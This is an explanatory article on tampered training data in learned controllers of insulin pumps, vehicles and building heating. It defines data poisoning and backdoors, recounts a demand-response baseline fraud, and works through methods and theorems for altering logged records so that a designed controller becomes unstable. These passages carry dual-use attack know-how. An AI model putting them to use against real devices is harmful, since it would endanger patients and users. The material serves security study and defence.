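# Tampered training data in the learned controllers of medical devices and other cyber-physical systems

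## Learned controllers in cars, electricity demand and medical devices

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the computers that sense it and act on it. Examples include a car with automatic lane keeping, a building whose heating follows the electricity price, and a person with diabetes who wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. In each case, software takes in measurements, computes a response and sends a command to a device that steers, heats or injects. Engineers can write that software from an understanding of the process (the mechanics of a vehicle, the flow of heat through walls, the physiology of glucose), but they increasingly derive part or all of it from recorded data.

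Anyone who can change the records a controller learns from may be able to change what the machine does. Security researchers call deliberate changes of this kind data poisoning. The danger depends on several conditions holding at once: the data must determine the controller, an outsider must be able to reach the data, a modest change must be enough, the checks before release must miss it, and the physical process must turn the resulting error into harm. Control engineers have their own vocabulary for how data come to determine a controller.

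### Feedback and stability

Control engineers call the physical process the plant, even when it is a patient's metabolism. The state is the set of numbers that describes the plant at a given moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The controller, or policy, is the rule that turns the measured state into an action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-loop control, which applies a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens, from closed-loop control, where each action depends on the observed state. A lawn sprinkler on a timer is open loop. In a closed loop, the measurements determine the next action and the action changes the next measurements, so an error can shrink or grow as the loop repeats.

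One variable is enough to show both outcomes. Let $s_t$ be the plant's distance from its target at step $t$, let $u_t$ be the action, and suppose the plant obeys

$$s_{t+1} = 1.2\,s_t + u_t.$$

Without control, the deviation grows by a fifth at every step. A controller can push back in proportion to the deviation, $u_t = K s_t$, where the number $K$ is the gain. The closed loop is then $s_{t+1} = (1.2 + K)\,s_t$. With $K = -0.7$ the factor is 0.5, and a deviation of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With $K = -0.1$ the factor is 1.1, and the deviation grows to 11, 12.1 and 13.3. Too strong a reaction also fails. With $K = -2.3$ the factor is −1.1, and the deviation goes from 10 to −11 to 12.1, overshooting further each time. The loop settles only if the factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, which here means a gain between −2.2 and −0.2. Real plants have many state variables, so a matrix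 replaces the single factor, but the same reasoning applies.

A stable control loop eventually settles, but it can do damage before then. For this reason, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a separate property from stability. Safety means staying within limits at all future times. A system can be within every limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later, like a car travelling at full speed three metres from a wall.

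### From records to a controller

To choose a good gain, the engineer in the example needs to know the 1.2 and the fact that one unit of action moves the plant by one unit. Traditionally, this knowledge comes from physics. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers write down the laws that govern the plant, state the desired behaviour, and derive a controller from the two. Data-driven control starts from recorded inputs and responses instead.

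*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) notes that engineers turn to data where a model from first principles is hard to derive, above all in plants with many inputs and outputs, whose interactions may cost too much to model. In medicine, data are also useful because patients differ from one another and change from week to week, so no single textbook value fits them all. According to *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2024), day-to-day insulin needs vary most in adults with type 2 diabetes; among people with type 1 diabetes, they vary most in very young children, and pregnancy markedly changes the body's sensitivity to insulin.

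There are three broad ways to get from records to a controller.

In the indirect method, control engineers first fit a model of the plant to logged data. Suppose the log of the example plant holds two steps. From a deviation of 10, the plant moved to 12 with no action and to 7 with an action of −5. The first step shows that the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 without action, and the second shows that a unit of action moves the plant by a unit. With noise and more variables, engineers need many more steps, and they either pick the model whose predictions have the smallest total squared error (least squares) or train a neural network to make the predictions. Either way, they then design the controller as if the fitted model were the plant, perhaps with some allowance for error.

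**Computing the controller directly.** The same two steps can also yield a controller without working out the 1.2. Adding −0.04 times the first step to 0.14 times the second gives a starting deviation of 1, an action of −0.7 and a result of 0.5. Because the plant is linear, an action of −0.7 per unit of deviation, the gain found above, will halve the deviation. Russo and Proutiere describe a general version of this calculation, which rests on a lemma by Willems and colleagues. They also describe another direct method, virtual reference feedback tuning. The engineer specifies how the finished loop should behave, works out what error signal a controller in that ideal loop would have received when the plant produced the recorded outputs, and picks the controller whose response to that signal best matches the recorded inputs.

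Which of the two works better seems to depend on how much data there is. *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2021) found that fitting a model first worked better on smaller datasets, because it only requires identifying a compact description of the plant, while the direct approach worked better on larger ones.

Both need records that contain enough information. Suppose that in every logged step the action happened to be −0.5 times the deviation, so that the plant went from 10 to 7 to 4.9. The true numbers, 1.2 and 1, fit that log exactly, but so do 0.9 and 0.4 and infinitely many other pairs. Engineers therefore try to record inputs that vary enough to reveal how the plant behaves, a condition called persistent excitation. Van Waarde and colleagues show that the amount of information needed depends on the task. The log above is not enough to identify the plant or the best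 gain, but it is enough to establish that a gain of −0.5 is stable, since every linear plant that could have produced the log multiplies the deviation by 0.7 at each step under that gain.

This guarantee is strong because it covers every plant that could have produced the records, but it does not apply if the real plant did not produce them.

One way to build a learned controller is to train a policy, a neural network that maps measurements to actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which may number in the billions in the largest robotics models. In imitation learning, the training set pairs states with the actions an expert took in them. The expert may be a human driver or an optimising controller that is too slow to run in the product. In reinforcement learning, the network improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, according to a numerical reward. Schoellig and colleagues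 work through a standard exercise in which a program is rewarded for swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and keeping it there. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes a reinforcement-learning program that learned to adjust insulin injections for type 2 diabetes by interacting with a model of the patient. If patient records influence such a simulator, they also influence the policy indirectly.

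Trained policies can handle camera images and other inputs that the linear methods cannot, but they lack most of the mathematical guarantees. The overview by Schoellig and colleagues lists stability guarantees for the linear methods when the noise has a known bound, but "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning. Engineers can compensate with a run-time guard, a simple and separately trusted component that limits what the learned controller may command.

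### Frozen, retrained and adapting controllers

The manufacturer trains a frozen controller once, tests it and releases it, and the controller applies the same rule until someone replaces it. A retrained controller is frozen between updates, but every so often the manufacturer gathers new records, possibly from machines already in use, trains the controller again and ships a new version. An adapting controller changes as it runs, using the measurements it takes. Adaptive control is much older than deep learning. Vernade and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when engineers tried it on high-performance aircraft and industrial plants whose behaviour shifted over time.

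The risk of tampering differs among these controllers mainly in its timing. Altered records can affect a frozen controller only before its release, and a retrained one at each update. They can affect an adapting controller at any time while it is in use, after the manufacturer has finished testing.

Insulin systems already on sale differ in whether they adapt to the user's data. In Boughton and Hovorka's comparison, Tandem's Control-IQ has no adaptive learning and works from pre-programmed settings, while Insulet's Omnipod 5 recalculates its baseline at each pump change from the user's recent total daily insulin. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G bases its background insulin rate and its estimate of insulin sensitivity largely on the previous five to seven days, according to *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*. The Omnipod 5 and the 780G adapt by updating a few numbers inside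 a fixed algorithm. This changes much less of the controller than retraining a neural network would, so bad data can still affect its behavior, but to a lesser extent.

### A car, a building and a patient

A driving system uses cameras and other sensors to estimate the car's position in its lane, its speed and its surroundings. Software turns these estimates into steering, throttle and brake commands, the car moves, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The learned parts can include a network that recognises lane markings and other vehicles, a model of how the car responds to the road, or a policy that copies human drivers. Schoellig and colleagues cite off-road vehicles that learn how different terrain disturbs their motion, and neural networks that imitate an optimising controller on production-grade automotive computers. At motorway speed a car travels about three metres in a tenth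 of a second, so nobody can review each command.

Heating is slower. A building's state includes the air temperature and the heat stored in its walls and floors, and a controller that sets the heat pump every few minutes can use that stored heat. Demand response means changing electricity use in response to grid conditions or prices. To reduce consumption at six in the evening, the controller can warm the rooms slightly above the usual setting in the afternoon and then let them cool. It needs a forecast of how fast they will cool, which depends on insulation, sunshine, occupants and open doors. Modelling every building by hand takes skilled work, whereas thermostat logs accumulate without extra work. The effects of a bad forecast appear over hours, as cold rooms or a failure to reduce demand.

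People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to supply it from outside. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin, a dosing algorithm and an insulin pump. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) describes the cycle. About every five minutes, the sensor transmits a reading, usually wirelessly. The algorithm, which may run on a phone or inside the pump, computes a dose from the reading, stored records, any meal the user has entered and an estimate of how much earlier insulin is still active. The pump infuses the dose under the skin, and the effect appears in later readings.

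Insulin takes time to absorb, so the algorithm has to base each dose on where glucose is heading. The example system in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Products differ in how they act on such estimates. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* identifies the MiniMed 670G as the first approved system (28 September 2016). It adjusts background insulin every five minutes, based on the gap between glucose and a preset target such as 120 mg/dL, how that gap has accumulated and how fast it is changing. Most of the other systems in Boughton and Hovorka's comparison use model predictive control or something close to it. The algorithm simulates the effect of different doses over the coming period, applies the first step of the best plan,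 and starts again at the next reading. The simulation relies on a model of the patient, so errors in the model cause errors in the dose.

The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of time a person's glucose lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* reports a recommended threshold of 70%, or just under 17 hours a day. Automated systems reach this threshold in ordinary use. Boughton and Hovorka cite data from more than 100,000 users of the MiniMed 780G, who averaged 72.3% of the time in range and 2.0% below it. They also cite trials in which systems of this type added roughly 8 to 12 percentage points, or two to three hours a day, compared with non-automated treatment. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* describes automated insulin delivery as the preferred method, which clinicians should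 now offer to most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes.

Time in range is a limited measure of safety, though, because it doesn't show how far glucose falls below the range. Fourteen minutes, about 1% of a day, lowers the percentage equally whether glucose is at 68 mg/dL or 40 mg/dL. Clinicians therefore count very low readings separately. A consensus framework from October 2026 requires less than 1% of time below 54 mg/dL and replaces the usual range with a tighter one of 70 to 140 mg/dL (summarised in Isaacs, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*).

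That framework is for fully closed-loop systems, which must work without the user announcing meals or exercise. Current products are hybrids that adjust insulin between meals and overnight, but users still have to announce meals because glucose rises after eating faster than insulin from the pump can act. Isaacs reports that neural-network systems are now in phase 3 trials, though it remains somewhat uncertain how quickly they adjust to changes in daily activity. In a neural network, the training records can determine the dosing rule itself, whereas in most pumps worn today, engineers chose the rule's form and the wearer's own records tune a few of its settings.

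## What counts as tampering with training data

Tampering with training data, also called data poisoning, means deliberately changing, adding or removing training records to make the resulting model or controller misbehave. Bad readings from a broken sensor don't count, because nobody acted on purpose. The person responsible can be an outsider, an employee, a data supplier or the patient. They must interfere with records the controller learns from before it finishes learning, which for an adapting controller means at any time while it is in use. They must also intend the controller to do its job badly, so a hospital that deletes records to protect patients' privacy has not poisoned the data, even if the controller ends up worse.

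NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a slightly narrower definition, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. Removing samples should also count as tampering. If someone deletes the records of every night when a patient's glucose fell too low, the remaining records are all genuine, but the training set no longer contains any examples of such nights.

### Attacks that leave the training data alone

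In the earlier example, the plant's deviation grows by a fifth at each step without control, and a gain of −0.7 halves it instead. If the true deviation is 10 and an attacker makes the sensor report 0, the controller does nothing and the deviation grows to 12. If the next readings are correct, the controller brings the deviation down to 6 and then to 3. The false reading is an example of run-time false data, which are false measurements or commands fed to a system in operation without changing what it has learned.

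Now suppose the attacker leaves the running system alone and edits the log the engineers worked from. In that log, an action of −5 took the plant from 10 to 7, and the attacker changes the 7 to a 2. In the fitted model, each unit of action now moves the plant by two units instead of one. The engineers still want to halve the deviation, so they choose a gain of −0.35. On the real plant, this multiplies the deviation by 0.85, so a deviation of 10 shrinks to 8.5 and then 7.2 instead of 5 and then 2.5. The controller will stay this sluggish until someone refits it from good data, even if every sensor is working perfectly.

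In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, researchers demonstrated a run-time false-data attack on insulin equipment. A commercial glucose sensor measured a simulated patient, and the researchers used a smartphone app to overwrite the true glucose values while the control loop was running. Researchers sometimes call this kind of attack "poisoning" too. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, use the word for attacks that change the latest measurements from which a controller plans but leave the stored records unchanged.

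An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a trained model. Unlike a false measurement, it may be an accurate sensor reading. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. The camera recorded the altered signs accurately.

An attacker can also alter the model directly, for instance by changing the stored gain from −0.7 to −0.1. Retraining from the original records repairs that damage, but if the records are poisoned, retraining reproduces it. The term "model poisoning" has no settled meaning. NIST uses it for control over a model's parameters, including through malicious code from a supplier, while the EU AI Act uses it for manipulating pre-trained components that go into training.

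### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

Some poisoning is meant to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this an attack on availability, because it makes the model unusable. In one early case, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate email, and it began to block real messages. The term "availability" fits controllers poorly, because a controller that keeps steering or dosing while it performs badly is a hazard, whereas users can switch off a bad spam filter. General degradation tends to show up in ordinary accuracy measures.

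A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour in a few chosen cases. For example, a poisoned glucose model might predict well except after large, late dinners. Such dinners make up a small share of the records, so the average error barely changes. NIST also describes attacks on a subpopulation, such as all patients who share certain features. These attacks require little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned samples they need is proportional to the size of the group.

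A backdoor is hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned records, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had picked. Others have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. Controlling the inputs to an insulin pump is a considerable extra demand, because the trigger would have to arrive through the sensor or the user's entries. An attacker who can already feed chosen readings to a pump also has less need of a backdoor.

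The poisoned model can be an attack detector instead of the controller. Operators of industrial plants often retrain these detectors on recent operating data because a plant's normal signals drift over time. NIST describes how an attacker could imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining, so that the detector later treats a real attack as normal.

An attacker's options depend on how many records they can alter and whether they can also alter the labels, the answers attached to the training examples. In a controller, the label might be the dose an expert gave or the plant's next measured state. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies the example and someone else labels it. Malware authors can do this by submitting files to a shared analysis service, where antivirus tools supply the labels. NIST's list of attacker capabilities also includes control of the model, its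 source code and its run-time inputs, and the ability to query the model and read its outputs.

Attackers' knowledge varies independently of their access. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's structure and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to query the model. Someone who has read the code of an open-source insulin system but has none of a patient's records is in between. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker to find the worst case, so a successful white-box experiment is weak evidence of what an attacker who knows less could do.

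### Hard cases

An adapting insulin pump uses the same glucose reading twice, first to set the current dose and later to adjust future ones. Suppose the sensor reads too high after breakfast. The pump gives extra insulin at once. That evening, its software also raises the breakfast dose from 5 units to 6, because the record makes the old dose look too small. The next morning the sensor works properly, but the user still gets 6 units. False run-time data caused the extra insulin on the first day, and a corrupted training record caused the extra unit on the second. If an attacker falsified the reading to shift the later doses, that is data poisoning. If the attacker wanted to change only the first dose, the lasting change is a side effect, though the records still need correcting.

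A falsified record counts as tampered training data if the software uses it to fit a model or parameter, regardless of how long the effect lasts. Niu and Lam list stored records, incoming sensor data and meal entries together as things an attacker could falsify in an insulin controller. The stored records include recent doses, from which the software estimates how much insulin is still active. A false dose entry could distort dosing for hours without changing anything the controller has learned.

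In some products, a false entry can have one effect at first and the opposite effect later. The iLet is an insulin system that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in May 2023. It starts from the user's body weight alone, and users announce each meal as small, medium or large instead of counting carbohydrates, according to the American College of Physicians' *Bionic pancreas cleared for patients with type 1 diabetes* (2023). The algorithm learns over time. Its background-insulin controller also adapts continually to the user, according to the clearance summary that Innolitics hosts. The manufacturer, Beta Bionics, warns users against announcing a meal as smaller than it is. A user who does so gets too little insulin for that meal, and their glucose runs high. The algorithm may then raise the meal dose, so the next announcement can bring too much insulin and low glucose.

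Patients sometimes enter false meals, usually for good reasons. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* (Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 12 women who used open-source insulin systems. The women said that their insulin needs changed over the menstrual cycle and that they had to adjust their treatment by hand. When changing her settings was not enough, one 46-year-old entered "fake carbs", carbohydrates she had not eaten, so that the algorithm would dose more aggressively. The habit is evidently common enough among iLet users that Beta Bionics' *Congrats on Going Bionic* advises against using "fake meals" to correct high glucose.

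A patient who deliberately enters false meal data to get more insulin is a rightful user giving the system false data at run time. This isn't data poisoning, because she wants more insulin now and isn't trying to make the controller worse. If the system learns from meals, she also unintentionally corrupts its training records, and if a manufacturer later uses her logs to train a controller for other people, that training data will contain the same error.

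A patient can be a poisoner, though. In *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) consider people whose wearable sensors monitor a condition with a large behavioural side, such as type 2 diabetes, addiction or obesity. Such a person might disguise where the data came from to influence the analysis, which meets the definition of poisoning if a model learns from those data. Ngabonziza and colleagues write that research on provenance, the verifiable record of where data came from and who has changed them, has not studied users as the attackers.

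The electricity case is stranger because every record in it was true. A grid operator that pays customers to use less power has to estimate how much they would otherwise have used, which is called the baseline. In 2007 the New England operator calculated a new participant's baseline as an average for each hour of the day over its first five business days. A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, normally generated most of its own power. According to the *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) from FERC, the US energy regulator, a consultancy advised the mill to turn its generator down during those five days and buy from the grid instead. The mill bought 30 to 45 megawatts during the daytime, compared with roughly 5 to 10 at other hours. It then returned to its usual routine and offered the difference as a reduction.

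The operator updated the baseline daily with new meter data, which should have corrected it, but the update skipped any day on which the operator had accepted an offer from the customer. The mill kept its inflated baseline in place for months by offering at the minimum price almost every weekday. The consultancy had told the mill to expect about $120,000 in extra power costs during the five days and to earn them back within a week. In its settlement with the mill, FERC (2013) put the total cost to consumers of reductions "that never occurred" at $3,336,964.63.

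The mill changed the behaviour that the meter recorded while the operator was learning from it. This should count as adding false training records, since the mill produced them to make the operator's estimate wrong. It resembles a clean-label attack, because the mill chose the example and the operator's own metering supplied the label. A provenance check would have passed the data, which came unaltered from the right meter. In *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, Ellman and Xiao treat this incentive as general and model customers who adjust their consumption on ordinary days to move the baseline. However, the Rumford baseline set a payment and did not control any equipment.

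A sensor fault isn't data poisoning, because nobody altered the data deliberately, but it can have the same effect. Niu and Lam mention miscalibration, and pressure on a glucose sensor when its wearer sleeps on it. Suppose this pressure makes the readings too low most nights for a week. An attacker who subtracted the same amounts from the same readings would produce an identical file, and the software would learn identical settings from it.

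### What turns on intent

A wrong setting on an insulin pump has the same effect on the dose whether a fault or an attack caused it. A limit on how much insulin the pump may deliver works equally well against both, and so does an alarm for low glucose.

Intent affects how bad the errors are likely to be. Faults affect records haphazardly, and some cancel out, whereas an attacker can pick the records that do the most damage and keep each change small enough to pass the checks. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, disturbances chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the controller caused tracking errors about ten times as large as random ones did, although these were disturbances to run-time data, not training data. Intent also changes the repair. After a fault, it may be enough to replace the sensor and discard its readings, but after an attack, everything the attacker could have reached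 is suspect.

In law, whether there was an offence can depend on intent. The rule FERC applied to the consultancy requires scienter, which roughly means knowingly or intentionally deceiving someone. If the mill's generator had simply broken down during the same five days, the baseline would have been just as wrong, but presumably nobody would have broken that rule. Meter data alone cannot distinguish a breakdown from deception. FERC relied on emails and sworn testimony, including the consultancy's acknowledgement that it had not expected the mill to reduce consumption. It ordered the consultancy to pay a $7.5 million penalty and give up $166,841.13. The consultancy contested this, and three years later FERC's petition to have the penalty affirmed was still before a federal court (Woodlock, 2016, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Silkman*).

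Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes the same distinction in developers' duties for high-risk systems, including AI used in medical devices. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain that the article treats unintended errors as a matter of robustness and deliberate interference as a matter of cybersecurity. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because developers have more control over faults. They also point out that the article requires organisational measures for robustness but only technical ones for cybersecurity. This suits data poisoning poorly, because much of the protection against it consists of deciding who may edit the records.

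False meals are also hard to classify under this division. The cybersecurity duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", which is an odd description of a patient using their own pump. The case probably falls under robustness, which covers errors that arise when a system interacts with people. A developer who finds a week of implausibly low readings may not know which duty applies until someone works out how the readings got into the data.

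### The argument in five premises

Tampered training data could make a machine hurt someone only if five conditions all hold for that machine.

1. *The data determine the controller.* Changing the records must change the commands. For most pumps worn today, this holds only weakly.
2. *Someone can reach the data.* They need access to the records the software will learn from, in time to affect the learning, and a reason to use it.
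3. *A modest change is enough.* If only a wholesale rewriting of the log could produce a dangerous controller, few people would be in a position to do it.
4. *The checks miss it.* In some industries there may be little to get past. Kulothungan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, report that the threat catalogues used to assess cyber-physical systems typically omit data poisoning, and that assessors seldom examine where training data came from.
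5. *The plant turns the error into harm.* A bad setting has to get past any run-time guard and past the people watching, and then push the vehicle, the building or the body somewhere dangerous. The Rumford scheme got as far as a wrong estimate and stopped at an overpayment.

Evidence that tampering can cause harm can weaken the case that an attacker could do it unnoticed. An experiment in which the attacker rewrites half the training set may produce a very bad controller, but a change of that size is harder to arrange and easier to notice. Results from different machines can't simply be combined either. Showing that a driving network can be poisoned and that an insulin pump can be hijacked does not show that anyone could poison the training data of an insulin pump.

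## How altered records produce an unstable controller

For a linear plant, it is possible to calculate exactly how the controller depends on its data. Control engineers write such a plant as

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k).$$

Here $x(k)$ lists the $n$ state variables at step $k$, and $u(k)$ lists the $m$ actions. The matrix $A$ determines how the state changes without any action, and $B$ determines how the actions affect it. The one-variable plant in the earlier examples has $A = 1.2$ and $B = 1$. A controller $u = Kx$ gives the closed loop $x(k+1) = (A + BK)\,x(k)$.

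Whether the loop settles depends on the factor $A + BK$ when the state has one variable, and on the eigenvalues of the matrix $A + BK$ when it has several. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks the state in some direction, and it can be a complex number if the state also rotates. The loop is stable if every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle (the circle of radius 1 around zero), but a single eigenvalue outside it is enough to make the state grow without bound.

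### When a log can stand in for the plant

Persistent excitation, the condition that the recorded inputs vary enough, has different orders. An input record is persistently exciting of order $L$ if no fixed weighted sum of $L$ consecutive inputs, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero throughout the record. A constant input fails at order 2, because each input minus the previous one is always zero. Random inputs almost always pass if the record is long enough, which means at least $(m+1)L - 1$ steps. Engineers need order $n + 1$ to determine $A$ and $B$, so a plant with four state variables and two actions needs at least 14 steps.

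Jan Willems and three colleagues proved in 2005 that a log of this kind can replace the model. Their result, the fundamental lemma, applies to linear plants that are controllable, meaning that the actions can steer the state anywhere. If the inputs vary enough, every trajectory of a given length that the plant could follow is a weighted sum of stretches of the log. An engineer can therefore predict the plant's behavior by combining pieces of the log. The earlier calculation that combined two logged steps to get a gain of −0.7 was a small example. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) extends the result to several separate recordings, which is useful because machines in service tend to produce many short logs.

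The lemma assumes that the log came from the plant. If someone alters the log so that it fits a different plant, the calculation still yields a good controller, but for the wrong plant. Fitting a model first doesn't avoid this. In *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design*, Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis (2021) showed how to turn this indirect method, which uses a least-squares fit, into a single direct calculation from the data. Both methods use the same records, so both can have the same error.

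Checking for persistent excitation doesn't do much to detect tampering either. The check measures the rank of the data, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, and altered data can vary as richly as unaltered data. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Informativity for Observability* (Takaki, Cetinkaya and Ishii, 2026) studies an attacker limited to transformations that preserve rank, because an operator who had chosen varied inputs would notice a loss of rank at once. Small alterations of this kind were enough to spoil a test of whether the measurements reveal the plant's full state.

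### Searching for the worst alteration

Russo and Proutiere treat poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the engineer picks the controller that best meets the design goal on the records as they stand. In the outer problem, the attacker picks the alteration that makes the engineer's choice perform worst on the true records:

$$\max_{u',\,y'} \; \mathcal{A}\big(u, y, K(u',y')\big) \quad \text{where } K(u',y') \text{ minimises } \mathcal{L}(u',y',K).$$

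Here $u$ and $y$ are the recorded inputs and outputs, $u'$ and $y'$ are the altered versions, $\mathcal{L}$ is the engineer's measure of error, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker's measure of damage. The attacker must also keep the total change to the inputs below a limit $d_u$ and the total change to the outputs below $d_y$. The attacker knows the engineer's design method and can read the records, but has no model of the plant.

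Every candidate alteration to the records leads to a different controller, and the damage has many local maxima across the possible alterations. Russo and Proutiere calculated how each controller parameter responds to each record, then used this to find alterations that reach a nearby local maximum. An attacker with the same constraints could therefore do at least as much damage as they found.

They also derived an upper limit on how far the controller can move, for the design method called virtual reference feedback tuning. If $\theta$ is the list of controller parameters from the true records and $\theta'$ the list from the altered ones, then

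$$\|\theta - \theta'\| \le \gamma \sqrt{n_k}\,\big(\|y\|\,d_u + \|u\|\,d_y\big),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of parameters and the double bars measure the overall size of a signal. The factor $\gamma$ shrinks as excitation grows, because its denominator measures how much the recorded signals vary in the direction where they vary least. With rich data, an attacker has to make larger changes to move the controller by the same amount, and larger changes are easier to notice. A controller with fewer parameters is also harder to move.

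This bound is a useful guide only for small alterations. Suppose an engineer estimates one parameter by dividing the input by the output in a single record, where both are 1. The estimate is 1. If an attacker shrinks the recorded output to 0.1, the estimate becomes 10, a change of 9, although the bound is only 0.9. Russo and Proutiere prove separately that an attacker who can change the inputs by any amount can produce any parameters they want.

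The simulations used a flexible transmission, a standard test plant, with 512 records and a six-parameter controller. In one version the engineer applied a brief pulse to the plant, and in the other a random signal, which excites the plant's dynamics far more. The attacker could alter every record. The table shows how often the closed loop with the resulting controller was unstable in 512 runs. The limits on the attacker's changes are given as percentages of each signal's overall size.

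| Change to inputs | Change to outputs | Unstable with pulse | Unstable with random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.78% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.78% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.56% | 88.9% |

Altering the outputs alone almost never made the loop unstable, so protecting the input record would have stopped nearly all of these failures. Random changes to the inputs at the 20% limit did little damage. In one of the worst failures, shown in the conference slides *Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021), the poisoned loop responded to a command of 1 with swings in the thousands.

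The last column seems to contradict the bound, because more exciting data should have made the controller harder to move but led to far more unstable loops. Russo and Proutiere leave open whether informative data help an attacker. The way they set the limits may partly explain the result. The random signal was about seven times as large overall as the pulse, so a limit of 10% let the attacker make changes about seven times as large. The attacker was also maximising the engineer's error, not instability, which may be why the pulse version failed less often when the attacker could change the outputs more.

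In an appendix, they attacked the direct method based on Willems' lemma, which De Persis and Tesi introduced in *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019). The plant was a simulated batch reactor, a chemical vessel that processes one load at a time. Very small changes to the recorded inputs made the loop unstable, and smaller changes were enough with 50 steps of data than with 15. In preliminary runs, output changes limited to 0.001 also made it unstable.

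Some of this fragility probably comes from the method rather than the attack, and it makes the attack easier. *Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR* (2024) analysed two direct methods and found that ordinary noise can keep them from reaching the right controller, however much data they use.

### Why a shift of two defeats every controller

An attacker who doesn't know the engineer's design method can't solve the inner problem, but Digge, Vanelli and colleagues proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) that such an attacker can still succeed. In their setting, the engineer runs an experiment with varied inputs and stores the results. The attacker alters the stored states but not the inputs, because the engineer chose the inputs and might notice a change. The engineer then designs, by any method,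 a controller of the form $u = Kx$ that stabilises the apparent plant, which is the plant that fits the altered records.

The theorem concerns alterations that make the plant look like $A + \delta I$ instead of $A$, with $B$ unchanged. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so each state variable appears to gain an extra $\delta$ times its own value at every step. If $|\delta| \ge 2$, every controller that stabilises the apparent plant destabilises the real one.

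The proof takes only a few lines. The apparent closed loop is $A + \delta I + BK$, which is the real closed loop $A + BK$ plus $\delta I$. Adding $\delta I$ to a matrix adds $\delta$ to each of its eigenvalues. If $\tilde\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the apparent loop, the matching eigenvalue of the real loop is $\lambda = \tilde\lambda - \delta$. The engineer has made sure that $|\tilde\lambda| < 1$, so

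$$|\lambda| \ge |\delta| - |\tilde\lambda| > 2 - 1 = 1.$$

The engineer places all the apparent eigenvalues inside a circle of radius 1. The real loop's eigenvalues are shifted sideways from these by 2, the full width of the circle, so they all lie outside it. The state therefore grows without bound in every direction.

For example, the plant $x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + u(k)$ is stable without a controller, so a deviation of 10 shrinks by itself to 9, then 8.1. With $\delta = -2$, it looks like $x(k+1) = -1.1\,x(k) + u(k)$, whose deviation changes sign and grows at each step. The engineer picks $u = 1.1x$, which would bring the apparent plant to its target in a single step. On the real plant, this multiplies the state by $0.9 + 1.1 = 2$ at each step, so a deviation of 1 passes 1,000 after ten steps. Any gain that stabilises the apparent plant lies between 0.1 and 2.1, which makes the real factor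 larger than 1 and the real plant unstable.

With $\delta = -1$, the plant appears to be $x(k+1) = -0.1\,x(k) + u(k)$, and whether the real loop is stable depends on the gain the engineer chooses. A gain of 0.5 gives an apparent factor of 0.4 but a real factor of 1.4, so the real loop is unstable. A gain of −0.4 gives an apparent factor of −0.5 and a real factor of 0.5, so both loops are stable. Digge and colleagues prove that for any shift of this kind smaller than 2, at least one controller stabilises both the apparent and the real plant.

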